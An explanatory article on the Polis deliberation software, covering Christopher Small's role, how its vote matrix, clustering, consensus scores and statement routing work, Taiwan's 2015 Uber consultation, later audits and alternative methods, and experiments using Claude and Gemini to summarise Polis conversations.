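# Christopher Small, Polis and public input into AI

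## Christopher Small and how Polis finds agreement

Polis is open-source web software for consulting large groups of people. Participants write short statements on a topic and vote on one another's. The software identifies who voted alike and which statements have support on all sides. Organisers in Taiwan used it in 2015 to gather views on how to regulate Uber. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, later used it to collect public views on how a model should behave.

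Christopher Small built Polis's mathematical engine. Colin Megill, its chief executive, and Michael Bjorkegren, a former Amazon developer, brought him in as the third founder, and Megill called him "instrumental early on in helping us find and implement those algorithms". Small has a mathematics degree from Evergreen, a college in Washington State, and worked for a few years at Luxel and then as a freelancer. In January 2012 he joined a computational biology group at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle, where, according to Fred Hutch's *Chris Small joins the team*, his job was to develop new ways of comparing large biological data sets. He still worked there in 2014, when GeekWire profiled Polis.

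Small wrote the engine in Clojure, a functional programming language. In Eric Normand's *Pre-West Interview*, from about 2015, he explained that he had come to love functional programming after some tinkering with Haskell and OCaml, and "thought it would be fun" to use it for the engine. In the abstract of his 2018 talk *Clojure on the cyberpunk frontier of democracy*, he called the engine "my very first Clojure project". By then he was chief data scientist of Polis and also built tools for HIV researchers at Fred Hutch. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) worked with researchers from Anthropic on *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, which examined what AI language models could add to the software. In mid-2024 his GitHub profile (metasoarous) listed him as founding board member and research director of the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit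 that now maintains Polis.

### From company to non-profit

Megill traces the idea to the Arab Spring and Occupy Wall Street, large, decentralised movements that had trouble communicating internally. The founders intended it for political leaders, but the early adopters came from data science and market research. In 2016 the company published its code under the AGPL v3, a licence that requires anyone who runs a modified version as a public service to share the changes. Participedia, a catalogue of methods for public participation, attributes the release to requests from Taiwan's government. Megill says it happened at that year's summit of g0v, a Taiwanese community of civic programmers. The non-profit Computational Democracy Project began in 2018, according to its *About Us* page. Megill says the full transition took place between 2018 and 2020, when he moved from chief executive of the company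 to the board of the non-profit. The project maintains the code and runs the main site, pol.is, while Taiwan's government and the city of Amsterdam have their own deployments. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Pol.is* entry, last evaluated in January 2026, lists the software as a verified digital public good.

Small's Clojure engine was still the reference version in 2026. Developers were preparing a Python replacement, and an April 2026 copy of their repair plan on GitHub lists 15 discrepancies between the two. The plan also records what the running code does where the published description is brief.

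### How a conversation runs

*Polis*, by Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), describes how a conversation works. It starts with a prompt from the convener, the person or body that sets it up. The convener usually adds a few seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. Anyone who finds a view missing can add it as a new statement of up to 140 characters, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis* page.

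The designers of Polis left out replies to statements because threads let individuals pull a conversation off topic. Moderators can remove abusive or irrelevant statements, or set the software to hold every new statement until they approve it. This gives them considerable power over what people vote on, and Small and colleagues acknowledge that the platform relies on "benevolent moderators".

The prompt also affects how well Polis works. "What problems are you facing?" works well in a group that understands the context, but "Should we ban all guns?" doesn't, because it is leading and a narrow yes-or-no question gives people little to write statements about. Polis is also poorly suited to ranking a set of options, because a vote records whether someone agrees but not how much they care. It needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements.

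Polis analyzes only the votes, not the text of the statements, so it handled Traditional Chinese without adaptation.

### From votes to a map

The votes go into a table called the vote matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree counts as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. Many cells stay empty because most people stop before they have seen every statement.

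Polis fills each empty cell with the average of the votes the statement received. Suppose 30 people agreed with a statement, 10 disagreed and 10 passed. The average is (30 − 10) / 50 = 0.4, so everyone who never saw the statement gets 0.4. The next stage of the analysis subtracts this average from every cell in the column, leaving an agree at 0.6, a pass at −0.4, a disagree at −1.4 and an unseen statement at 0. An unseen statement therefore doesn't move a participant in any direction, but a pass moves them slightly toward the side that liked the statement less than average.

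Because Polis fills in missing votes, someone who has cast only two votes has a row made up almost entirely of zeros and lands near the middle of the map, next to people who really do hold middling views. To keep people with few votes from clumping there, Polis leaves out participants with fewer than seven votes. Small and colleagues chose this threshold through experience and call it "somewhat arbitrary". The reference code makes exceptions for small conversations. If there are fewer than seven statements, voting on all of them is enough, and if fewer than 15 people qualify, the software uses the 15 most active voters instead.

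Each remaining participant is a row of perhaps a hundred numbers, or a point in a space of a hundred dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces these dimensions to two, so that the points can be plotted on a screen. It finds the direction along which participants differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most. Polis keeps only these two. Each direction is a weighted mixture of statements, and a statement gets a large weight, or loading, if votes on it correlate with votes on many others. The software computes the directions by power iteration, a method that improves a trial answer step by step. When new votes come in, it starts from the previous answer, so it can update the map during a live conversation.

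PCA is old and well understood, but imperfectly suited to Polis. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) objects that it was not designed for the kind of binary data Polis collects.

One more correction follows. Even above the seven-vote minimum, people who voted on little sit closer to the centre than people who voted on a lot, simply because more of their cells are zero. Polis therefore multiplies each participant's position on the map by

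√(C / C_p)

where C is the number of statements in the conversation and C_p the number on which participant p voted. In a conversation of 100 statements, someone who voted on all of them stays put, and someone who voted on 25 moves twice as far from the centre. The ratio without the square root would move that second person four times as far. The designers tried this and found it too aggressive early on, since it amounts to assuming that a person's first few votes predict all the later ones.

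Small and colleagues describe this whole treatment of missing votes as "somewhat ad hoc" and say that it rests on assumptions that Polis breaks. The correction would be reasonable if people voted on a random sample of statements, but the software tends to show statements with high loadings first. A newcomer's early votes therefore already place that person far from the centre, and the correction overshoots. The treatment also does not account for the unreliable averages of statements with few votes. In 2021 the software also had a bug that counted statements removed by moderators as if everyone had voted on them, which weakened the correction in heavily moderated conversations.

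### Opinion groups

Polis next uses k-means to look for clusters on the map. The algorithm places K centres, assigns every participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. A first pass with K set to 100 produces small clusters, mainly to reduce the amount of data the display needs. A second pass merges these into the opinion groups that participants see.

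For that second pass, the software tries K = 2, 3, 4 and 5 and keeps the value with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how close people are to their own group compared with the nearest other group. Early in a conversation the best value can change every few votes, so the display changes only after a new K has come out best four times in a row. Because the range starts at 2, Polis will split any conversation into at least two groups, even if opinion has no real divide.

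Polis forms the groups from the two-dimensional map, not the full table of votes, so a disagreement that does not line up with the map's two axes has little effect on them. Users have run into this with the project's automatic report, which ranks statements by how "divisive" they are. According to a reply to phoqui in *Divisiveness/consensus metric in automatic report*, a statement can split participants heavily and still rank low if the split does not line up with those axes. The report measures how well a statement predicts a person's place on the map. The person who replied acknowledged that the metric's name does not convey this.

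Conveners can let participants watch the map as it forms, with outlines around the groups. Small and colleagues began with the hypothesis that showing people their own group and the common ground in real time would help move deadlocked issues forward. But some audiences found the full map off-putting, and when Small and colleagues wrote, no study had measured how seeing it affects voting.

### Scoring agreement

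To describe the groups, Polis needs an estimate of how likely a member of a group is to cast a particular kind of vote on a statement. For a vote v (agree, disagree or pass) and a group g, the estimate is

P(v, g) = (1 + votes of kind v in g) / (2 + all votes in g)

The extra 1 and 2 keep small numbers of votes from producing extreme results. With them, a statement whose only vote in the group is an agree shows 2/3 agreement instead of 100%. A statement without votes starts at 1/2. After a few dozen votes, the correction has little effect.

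Representativeness then measures how far a statement sets a group apart:

R(v, g) = P(v, g) / P(v, everyone outside g)

In a hypothetical conversation, 60 people in group A and 20 in group B all vote on two statements. Statement X gets 60 agreements in A and 4 in B, while statement Y gets 42 in A and 14 in B. For X, the estimated probability of agreeing is 61/62 in A and 5/22 in B, so a member of A is 4.3 times as likely to agree. For Y, the estimates are 43/62 and 15/22, a ratio of 1.02. Agreement with X is therefore good evidence of which group a person belongs to, unlike agreement with Y, which is almost no evidence.

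A high ratio may be luck if few people voted, so Polis multiplies it by a test statistic, essentially from Fisher's exact test, that grows with the evidence for a real difference between the groups. Polis looks first for statements that a group is unusually likely to support, and if it finds none, for those the group is unusually likely to reject. The reference code also multiplies by the group's probability of voting that way and by a test of whether that probability exceeds one half. These two factors keep out a statement that a fifth of the group supports and hardly anyone else does, which would have a high ratio but could not fairly represent the group's opinion.

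The score for common ground uses the same estimates. Group-aware consensus is the product of the probabilities of agreeing, taken over all the groups:

Consensus = P(agree, group 1) × P(agree, group 2) × … × P(agree, last group)

X has more agreement overall than Y, 80% against 70%, but the product reverses the order. X scores 61/62 × 5/22 = 0.22, and Y scores 43/62 × 15/22 = 0.47. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* page, the purpose is to counter the "tyranny of the majority", because one small group united against a statement can hold its score down, however enthusiastic everyone else is. Group size has little effect on the score, so the 20 people in B carry as much weight as the 60 in A.

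The product does not require a majority in every group, though. A statement with 95% agreement in one group and 50% in the other scores about 0.47, the same as Y. The score also does not show how much evidence it is based on. A new statement in a two-group conversation starts at 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, already above X.

A more serious weakness is that the ranking depends on where the software draws the groups. Suppose that votes on other statements lead it to split A into four groups of 15, making five groups including B. Nobody has changed a vote on X or Y, but X now scores (16/17)⁴ × 5/22 = 0.18. If Y's 42 agreements in A are split 11, 11, 10 and 10 among the new groups, Y drops to 0.14, and X ranks first. Each additional group adds a multiplication, which lowers Y's score more than X's because Y's support in A was broad but lukewarm and X's was near-unanimous. The Computational Democracy Project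 acknowledges that the metric "can vary significantly" with the choice of groups and concludes that the clustering method deserves careful thought.

The same arithmetic means that scores from different conversations can't be compared directly. Agreement of 70% in every group gives a score of about 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five. Taking the square root of the first score and the fifth root of the second would bring both back to 0.7, but the published score isn't adjusted this way. It can safely rank statements only within one conversation, and only while the groups stay the same.

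### Choosing the next statement

In a conversation with hundreds of statements, few people will vote on them all, so it matters which ones they see. Polis picks the next statement at random but gives some better odds than others, a procedure known as routing. The weight of a statement is

Priority = [P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

Here the probabilities are calculated across all participants, N is the number of votes the statement has received, and E is its "extremity", meaning how far from the centre of the map a participant would be placed if they had agreed with this statement and voted on no others. The chance that a participant sees the statement next is its priority divided by the total priority of all statements still open to that participant.

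P(agree) favours statements that might become points of consensus. The second factor lowers the priority of statements that people often pass on, since frequent passing often means that the wording is unclear or the point irrelevant. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* page mentions an unresolved concern that people may also pass on expert contributions because of their technical language. The factor with E favours statements that help to place people on the map. The last factor favours new statements. It is 9 for a statement without votes, falls to 2 after 15 votes and is close to 1 after 30. Squaring the product strengthens all these preferences.

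The boost for new statements is large. A statement with no votes starts with both probabilities at 1/2, so if E is zero, its priority is (0.5 × 0.5 × 9)², or about 5.1. An established statement with 70% agreement, 10% passes and the same E has a priority of about 0.4, so the new one is about 13 times as likely to come up.

P(agree) fits less well with the rest of the design. The consensus score is designed to keep a large group from outvoting a small one, but the routing formula counts everyone together. In the conversation above, a statement that all 20 members of B support and all 60 members of A reject has an estimated agreement of 21/82, compared with 57/82 for Y. After squaring, Y gets about seven times the weight, though the other statement's extremity may well make up the difference, since a statement that divides the groups this cleanly tends to have a high E. The Computational Democracy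 Project's *Semi Randomly* page adds that any statement approved by moderators can still reach any participant at any time.

Small and colleagues call the routing "ad hoc and heuristic" too. The boost for new statements fades at the same rate in a conversation of 30 statements as in one of 1,000, although they think the rate should probably depend on the total. Routing also cannot undo the effect of timing, because people who come early and never return miss everything written after they leave, and early statements collect more votes than late ones. Some of this may change as the new Python engine takes over. In the April 2026 copy of the repair plan, that engine did not yet compute priorities, and without them the server gives every statement the same chance of being shown.

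## Taiwan's Uber consultation and later tests of Polis

Polis had its first large trial in national policy in 2015, when Taiwan was deciding how to regulate Uber. Polis reached the government through g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), the community of civic programmers. In spring 2014, the student-led Sunflower Movement had occupied Taiwan's parliament for 22 days to protest a trade deal with Beijing. Groups in the surrounding streets debated the deal, and technical crews broadcast the debates. In *vTaiwan*, Liz Barry (2016) writes that g0v came out of the protests with more public credibility than the government.

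That December Jaclyn Tsai, the minister in charge of technology policy, went to a g0v hackathon and asked for a platform on which the whole country could discuss policy. Volunteers built vTaiwan (the v stands for "virtual") within weeks. Tsai had offered to bind the government to the results, but in practice the government either acts on the points of consensus or explains, one by one, why it can't yet.

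vTaiwan first ran on Discourse, ordinary forum software with topics and replies. Three volunteers moderated it full time, yet consultations drew only tens of people on average. Meanwhile Chia-Liang Kao, a co-founder of g0v, had tried Polis on a dispute among Taiwan's open-source conference organisers, and seeing where the opposing groups agreed helped them settle it. vTaiwan switched to Polis, and participation rose a hundredfold by Barry's account.

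Polis became the first of four stages. The second is a broadcast meeting where officials and academics respond to what people wrote. The third is a face-to-face meeting of the affected parties, also broadcast, and the fourth is the government's answer.

### The Uber conversation

The dispute was about uberX, a service in which people drove passengers in their own cars. The Polis conversation ran for four weeks in the summer of 2015, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. The organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers through the drivers' own groups and reached the wider public through Facebook, paying for advertising to get a mix of regions and genders. In its introduction, *UberX 自用車載客*, vTaiwan asked people to begin each statement with "I feel" and explained that the aim was to find distinct groups and shared views, not to take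 a headcount.

Small and colleagues report that close to 2,000 people took part and that 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. They were stricter than the developers would now advise, because Polis did not yet have routing and every weak statement used up participants' time. Excluding the removed statements and the people who had cast fewer than seven votes left 1,238 participants and 98 statements. Shareable puts the total at 3,000 participants, and g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* puts it at more than 4,000.

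Small and colleagues compare the turnout favourably with that of opinion polls. But pollsters try to draw a representative sample, whereas these participants were people whom a group or an advert had reached and who cared enough to click. Their votes are good evidence of which arguments people were making and which participants held the same combinations of views, but weak evidence of how many people in Taiwan held each view.

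The software found two groups, one in favour of Uber and one against. The first axis of the map separated them and explained 22% of the variance in the votes, while the second explained only 6.2%. This steep drop supports the idea of one main divide, but the two axes together cover just 28% of the variance, so the map from which Polis forms its groups leaves out most of the variation in how people voted. The second axis tracked attitudes to regulation and explained little of the variance because most people wanted some regulation. Those most hostile to regulation tended to be strongly for or against Uber.

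The anti-Uber group worried about public safety, lax rules, unfair competition with taxi companies and a lack of transparency. The pro-Uber group preferred Uber's service, considered its drivers safer and the company sufficiently regulated, and thought ride-sharing was a different category from taxis. Yet both groups agreed that drivers should have liability insurance, that regulation should be fair, that ride-sharing could reduce waste and offer flexible work, and that taxi quality was uneven. One of the most popular statements was that the government should respond to Uber by improving how it evaluated and supervised taxis, so that taxis could match Uber's service.

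Agreement depended heavily on wording. The anti-Uber group rejected the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but accepted that taxi services could improve. Small and colleagues see this as a strength of letting people write their own statements, since a fixed questionnaire might have offered only the divisive version. It also means some of the agreement depended on the statements being general. Anyone can support fair regulation without giving anything up, and the two groups still disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough. The agreement on insurance was more useful to a ministry because it pointed to a specific rule.

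### From votes to taxi rules

On 27 August 2015 vTaiwan held an in-person meeting. According to the transcript on archive.tw (2015), the attendees included Tsai, officials from three ministries, academics, managers from Uber and Taiwan Taxi, and the chairman of Taipei's taxi association. Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who later became digital minister, presented six joint recommendations from Polis and acknowledged that some contradicted each other.

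Wang Mu-heng of the transport ministry objected to the idea that uberX was ride-sharing. He argued that Uber was running a transport business because it set the fares, trained the drivers and dispatched the cars. The ministry considered its cars high-grade illegal taxis. Taiwan's cities already had too many taxis, and their drivers earned little. Uber's managers, who had studied the same Polis results, stressed that both groups wanted new rules for a new kind of service. In a written analysis, Uber noted that 81% of participants who had used its service agreed with a statement about safety, compared with 34% of those who hadn't, and concluded that it needed to explain its safety measures better.

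Wang did concede, with reference to the online comments, that taxis had faults. He added that the government was already discussing a category of higher-grade taxis. That matters for judging what the consultation achieved, because its best-known result was a new kind of taxi. By Barry's account, the government pledged that:

- taxis would no longer have to be yellow
- high-end taxis could work through apps, provided they did not undercut the meter
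- the apps would show the car, the driver, the estimated fare and customer ratings
- the operators would report each ride to the Ministry of Finance for tax.

In a later conversation published on archive.tw, Tang credits the 2015 consultation with creating this "e-taxi" category, which allows surge pricing but not fares below the meter. The consultation may well have shaped the category, but Wang's remark suggests the ministry already had something similar in mind.

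Tang lists as "ratified consensus" that private cars dispatched through a digital platform should be legal, with street pick-ups reserved for yellow taxis. This went further than the government's "diverse taxi" plan. A December commentary in the Taipei Times (2016) points out that the plan still required dedicated commercial vehicles and drivers. Tang also records agreement that the government should support similar platforms run by cooperatives in underserved areas, but no clear agreement on whether to do it through research subsidies or tax incentives.

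The settlement did not last. By 2019 Uber was working with rental-car companies and about 10,000 of their drivers, and the transport ministry proposed a rule to separate rental cars from taxis. Uber's *Service Continues* complains that the ministry excluded drivers, consumers and platforms from its 60-day consultation. Uber had an obvious interest in saying so, but a commentary in the Taipei Times (2019) also called the rule crude and said its unstated purpose was to keep Uber out.

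Sources differ on how much else vTaiwan has changed. According to g0v, it had handled 26 cases by February 2018, and 80% of them, or about 21, had led to decisive government action. In one of these, a Polis conversation in 2016 helped break a six-year deadlock over online alcohol sales. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, credit vTaiwan with over 200,000 participants and contributions to 26 pieces of legislation. The matching number may be a coincidence, but it looks as though the 26 cases were later misreported as 26 laws, in which case the figure is also several years old. Polis also became part of Join, a larger participation platform. Small and colleagues report that half of Taiwan's citizens subscribe to Join.

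### What Polis added

vTaiwan's first case was a consultation on closely held companies that opened in February 2015 on the old Discourse forum. It gathered about 200 suggestions, and parliament passed the resulting law three months later. vTaiwan could therefore produce legislation without Polis. Legislators had their own reasons to cooperate, since after the occupation, as Barry notes, they wanted to show goodwill.

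Polis brought in many more people and gave the face-to-face meeting an agenda that neither Uber nor the taxi companies had written. The detailed rules came later. For example, one joint recommendation was that Uber should pay tax in a way the public would find convincing, which the government's pledge later specified as reporting for every ride. Much of the published evidence for this sequence comes from people involved in it. Small and colleagues built the software, and Tang is a co-author of the other main study, by Hsiao, Lin and colleagues (2018), also titled *vTaiwan*.

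Some critics doubt that voting on separate statements can produce consensus. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, the leader of a Dutch civic association that tried Polis once and gave it up. He saw "no substantive connections" between the statements Polis had identified as consensus, and he thinks consensus requires physical discussion. Connor, a linguistic anthropologist, argues that Polis creates "illusions of consensus" by detaching opinions from the people and conflicts behind them. She describes consensus statements as those with the most agreement within each group, but this overlooks the group-aware score, which requires support across groups. Her broader objection still applies, because people can agree with the same sentence for incompatible reasons. Nobody from the Computational Democracy Project answered her requests for contact.

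vTaiwan's own practice is closer to de la Rive Box's position than Connor's argument suggests, since it follows the vote with a discussion. A field trial in December 2024 measured what such a discussion can do. For vTaiwan's consultation on AI regulation, 104 people voted on Polis, and the organisers picked five statements that had divided them. At a workshop in Taipei, 44 people rated these on a five-point scale before and after discussing them. Yang and Bachmann found that 53.1% of voters changed their answer on the statement that moved most people and 30.0% on the one that moved fewest. On one statement the average went from slight disagreement (−0.17 on a scale from −2 to 2) to agreement (0.69), while on another it moved further towards disagreement.

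So the positions that Polis records may be far from settled. But the trial can't show that discussion improved them, because participants chose to come, there was no comparison group, and the live display of votes may have drawn people towards the prevailing view, as Yang and Bachmann acknowledge.

### Gelauff's study of 119 conversations

In *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), Lodewijk Gelauff, a research affiliate at Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, examined how Polis works across many conversations. He searched the web for published Polis data and found usable records of 271 conversations. His main analysis covers the 119 with at least 100 voters and a clear voting period. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements.

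He could not reproduce the reported opinion groups from the exported data. Each update of the map and the groups starts from the previous one, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes and moderation decisions arrived. The export contains only the final state. Random variation in the starting point is a much smaller problem, because the grouping was identical 97.8% of the time in Gelauff's repeated runs.

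Gelauff then recomputed the number of groups from the final votes, with the same limits of two to five but without the earlier states. Of the 112 conversations for which he could do this, 70 had the same number of groups as reported, 33 had more and 9 had fewer. The reported results had five groups in only 3 conversations, while the recomputed results had five in 12. He doesn't claim the new numbers are better.

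Organisers often present the number of groups as a finding about the public, and changing that number can change the consensus ranking. Agreement "across both groups" is therefore only as reliable as the division into two. Statements with near-unanimous support should still rank high under most other groupings, but an organiser would need to check those with 70% support.

Routing creates another difficulty because it favours statements that people agree with, which affects which statements get votes. If ten people have voted on a statement and all agreed, its estimated probability of agreement is 11/12, and if all ten disagreed it is 1/12. Polis squares the ratio of 11, so the first statement has 121 times the weight of the second if they are equally far from the centre of the map. After 30 unanimous votes on each, it has 31², or 961, times the weight. Few statements are so one-sided, and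 one with seven agreements out of ten has only four times the weight of one with three. Still, if the first voters come from one camp, a statement that the other camp would support may rarely be shown again.

This could make participants seem to agree more than they do. In Gelauff's data, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. Polis also records an automatic "agree" from whoever submits a statement. But he can't tell how much of the agreement comes from routing, since people may write statements they expect others to like.

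A bug may help to find out. From March 2025 until the intended weights were restored in July 2026, the software gave every statement the same chance of being shown, although its documentation described the weighted system. Conversations run in those 16 months therefore did not use the published method, and comparing them with earlier ones requires care. A claim of consensus is no weaker under equal chances, however, because they remove the tilt towards agreement. Gelauff suggests comparing the two periods as a natural experiment. Polis also used equal chances until January 2018, so the weighting did not affect the Uber results.

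His evidence on moderators is more reassuring. In open-ended conversations, where new statements kept coming in, moderators rejected 44.8% of the statements participants submitted. If moderators were suppressing unpopular opinions, the rejected statements should have attracted more disagreement than others. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements with others in the same conversations that had as many votes. The rejected statements drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement, but mostly because participants passed on them more often, and the increase in disagreement was not statistically significant. This is consistent with moderators removing unclear or irrelevant statements. The comparison can't rule out bias in a particular conversation, or in the many cases where moderators rejected a statement before anyone had voted on it.

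Gelauff could check all this because the code is open and organisers can publish every vote in anonymous form. He found the routing bug by reading the source code. The exported data doesn't include when moderators acted, when the software recalculated the groups or which statements each person saw, so he asks developers to record this information. He advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting has closed. He acknowledges that the developers had already documented most of the mechanisms he criticises.

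Polis's open code has also led to related systems. The Slovak group DEMDIS runs a copy of Polis and accounts for 22 of the 119 conversations, and Britain's Department for Education has its own branded version. Others, including EJ in Brazil and Agora, have rewritten the method. Agora lets participants choose the order in which they see statements. Agora and Finland's Voxit now compute their groups with Red Dwarf, a separate Python implementation, so Gelauff's findings about the original engine may not apply to them.

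### Competing ways to summarise the votes

The published votes also let researchers test other ways of summarizing them. Ranking statements by total support can leave out the views of a large minority. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne, Procaccia and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a population split 51 to 49. If each side supports its own set of statements, the list of the most popular ones contains only those supported by the 51%. Polis tries to correct this by also showing statements that represent each opinion group.

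Computational social choice, the study of voting rules as algorithms, offers a solution that doesn't require sorting participants into groups. Davide Grossi's *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* describes one such rule. Each participant adds 1 to a list's score for the first statement on it that they support, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. Suppose the list has room for ten statements and 100 participants are split 51 to 49, as above. Five statements from each side score about 228.3. Replacing one of the minority's statements with a sixth from the majority adds 51/6, or 8.5, but loses 49/5, or 9.8, so the best list is split evenly.

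*Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) addresses contradictions between statements chosen to represent a group, a problem Tang ran into with the six recommendations. The paper proposes a method for selecting consistent sets of statements, but a moderator, the participants or a text-analysis program has to identify which statements conflict.

Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, compared all three approaches in a randomised trial for a master's thesis at MIT. A nationally representative sample judged how well the summaries represented their concerns, and the social-choice method consistently did better than Polis's clustering. This is direct evidence against treating Polis's groups as the best way to summarise a conversation, though it doesn't show which statements have real support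 across a divide. Venkat concludes that the social-choice method needs more theoretical work before practical use.

Grossi objects that the groups can be unfair to people with unusual views. The k-means algorithm minimises the total squared distance between participants and the centres of their groups. A few people with unusual views add little to that total, so they can end up in a group whose centre is far from their own views. "Fair clustering" algorithms give them some protection. Grossi also questions filling in missing votes with averages, because it attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. He presents fair clustering for deliberation as an open research problem and doesn't show that it would have changed the result of a real conversation. Someone could test this on public vote records like those Gelauff collected.

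## The 2023 experiments with Claude

Polis makes opinions easy to collect, but Small and his co-authors estimate that analysing one conversation takes dozens of hours of expert work, which includes reading hundreds of statements, sorting them by topic, working out what each group stands for and writing a report that officials can use. Wright, who has run Polis consultations in New Zealand, lists moderation and report writing as "difficult and time-consuming" in *Pol.is and the Quest for Public Deliberation at Scale* (2024). Sam Ford, who helped organise two large consultations in Kentucky, told StateScoop that "the more successful you are, the harder it becomes" to do anything with the results.

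Polis's mathematics does not use the wording of a conversation, but large language models (LLMs), AI systems that predict and produce text, could help with it. In June 2023 Small and colleagues published pilot experiments with Anthropic's Claude. The team combined Polis's developers with Anthropic researchers, so both groups had a stake in the results.

### The Bowling Green data

Most of the experiments used a conversation from Bowling Green, Kentucky, a city of about 65,000 people. In February 2018 the local newspaper and the American Assembly, a policy institute at Columbia University, asked residents what should change to make the area a better place to live. According to Bowling Green Daily News' *Civic Assembly reveals consensus on many issues* (2018), 2,026 people took part over 11 days and 403 of them wrote statements. The average participant voted on 111 of the 609 statements.

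People mostly wrote about traffic, local development and the price of cable and internet service. Some of their statements on these subjects drew only 2 to 3% disagreement. *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report* also mentions divisive subjects, such as immigration and LGBTQ rights, but they took up much less of the conversation. The Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization* presents this as agreement in a town "ravaged and divided" by national politics. Joe Karaganis of the American Assembly explained it more plainly, saying that people chose to talk about things they agreed on.

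That makes Bowling Green an easy test for software that describes common ground, because a summary reporting broad agreement will usually be right. The results had also been public for five years by 2023, so they may have been in Claude's training data.

### Topics and summaries

An LLM can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called its context window, is measured in tokens of roughly four English characters each. If every statement used the full 140 characters, 609 statements would take up about 21,000 tokens, not counting the votes. The first version of Claude in the experiments had a window of 8,000 tokens, so Small and colleagues gave it the statements in batches and asked it to find the topics.

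A model that reads statements in batches can't compare those in different batches, so it may return the same subject under two names. In one summary, which Connor quotes, Claude found agreement about "traffic, public amenities, media/technology, urban planning, and transportation". Traffic and transportation overlap, and a council couldn't learn from the list what people had agreed to do about either.

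A newer version of Claude had a context window of 100,000 tokens, enough for every statement together with each group's votes. Small and colleagues concluded that context limits had "a significant impact on insight and quality". This is plausible, since a summary can't cover statements the model wasn't given. But the researchers relied on their own judgement of the output and did not ask readers to compare Claude's summaries blind with an analyst's report. Fluent text can easily look more insightful than it is. Venkat's later trial, in which a representative sample rated summaries from different algorithms, shows that such a test is feasible.

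The proposal caught on anyway. Wright describes a "Polis 2.0" with a beta feature in which an LLM writes a report while the conversation is still running. His slides are dated April 2024 but cite a survey from 2025, so the description is probably from 2025 or later. He also says that the new AI features will cost money, although the basic software is free. Part of the code is open to outsiders, and a third-party tutorial, *Polis 2.0 Pipeline*, shows how to run its analysis of statements on published data. Connor wrote in 2026 that Polis "does not currently use large language models". This is true of the voting and the opinion groups, which still come from the votes alone, but not of the new reports.

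### Bowling Green in 2025

The largest public trial of AI summaries took place in the same town. Warren County, which includes Bowling Green, expects to grow from 143,000 people to 233,000 by 2050. From 14 February to 17 March 2025 it asked anyone who lived, worked or spent time there what they wanted to see over the next 25 years. Ford's company, Innovation Engine, helped run the consultation. Participants voted on Polis. After voting closed, Sensemaker, a tool from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw, sorted the ideas and wrote a report using Google's Gemini model. Apolitical describes it as Jigsaw's first large-scale use of Sensemaker in a live consultation.

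Government Technology reports 7,890 participants and over a million votes. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* counts 3,940 ideas, which Sensemaker sorted into 12 topics and about 70 subtopics. The invitation covered the whole county, and 7,890 is about 5.5% of its 143,000 residents, though organisers and reporters often describe the turnout as one in ten Bowling Green residents.

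More than half the ideas had agreement from at least 80% of the people who voted on them. The project team estimated that Sensemaker saved 28 days of work on average, according to Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI*. If that is roughly right, the software removed much of the bottleneck that Small and colleagues had described two years earlier. In later surveys, 83% of responding residents expected the report to lead to a better plan, and Apolitical adds that 96% of local leaders found it easier to represent their community. These figures measure satisfaction and don't show whether the report left out something important.

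Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, notes that the software correctly picked out a widespread wish for Bowling Green to develop its own identity and not try to be Nashville. She argues that a generic tool would have missed this. The example counts against the fear that AI summaries have to be bland. But the software may not have needed the "intimate knowledge" of the region that she credits it with, because residents were writing about Nashville themselves. One popular idea was to expand specialist medical care so that people wouldn't have to drive to Nashville.

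She also counts the ideas differently, reporting 2,000 submissions from which the AI identified 3,940 separate concepts, whereas Google and Jigsaw say that residents shared 3,940 ideas. The difference affects the estimate of how much of the conversation a typical person saw. A million votes from 7,890 people is about 127 each, which would cover 3% of 3,940 statements or 6% of 2,000, compared with 18% in 2018.

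MIT Technology Review (2025) called government action on the results "the real test". The clearest sign of action so far is that the county has approached the federal government about money for the riverfront, which the county's chief executive, Doug Gorman, described as a clear priority in the data. Residents had asked for much the same thing in 2018, when a statement calling for more development of downtown and the riverfront had the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement in the earlier conversation, 144 votes to 3. The 2025 report may have strengthened the county's case for federal money, but anyone could already have found the idea by sorting the list of statements from 2018.

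### Consensus statements written by AI

Small and colleagues also asked Claude to write new statements that were "likely to get consensus", starting from its own summary. Because a summary can be wrong, they wanted participants to be able to check the model's account of their views, which they could do by voting on these statements during a conversation. They also thought people might "feel understood", an idea from Nonviolent Communication, a method of resolving conflict in which a facilitator first reflects each side's position back to it. They expected this to help common ground emerge faster. They insisted on telling participants that a conversation contained AI-written statements, although these would look the same on the screen as everyone else's.

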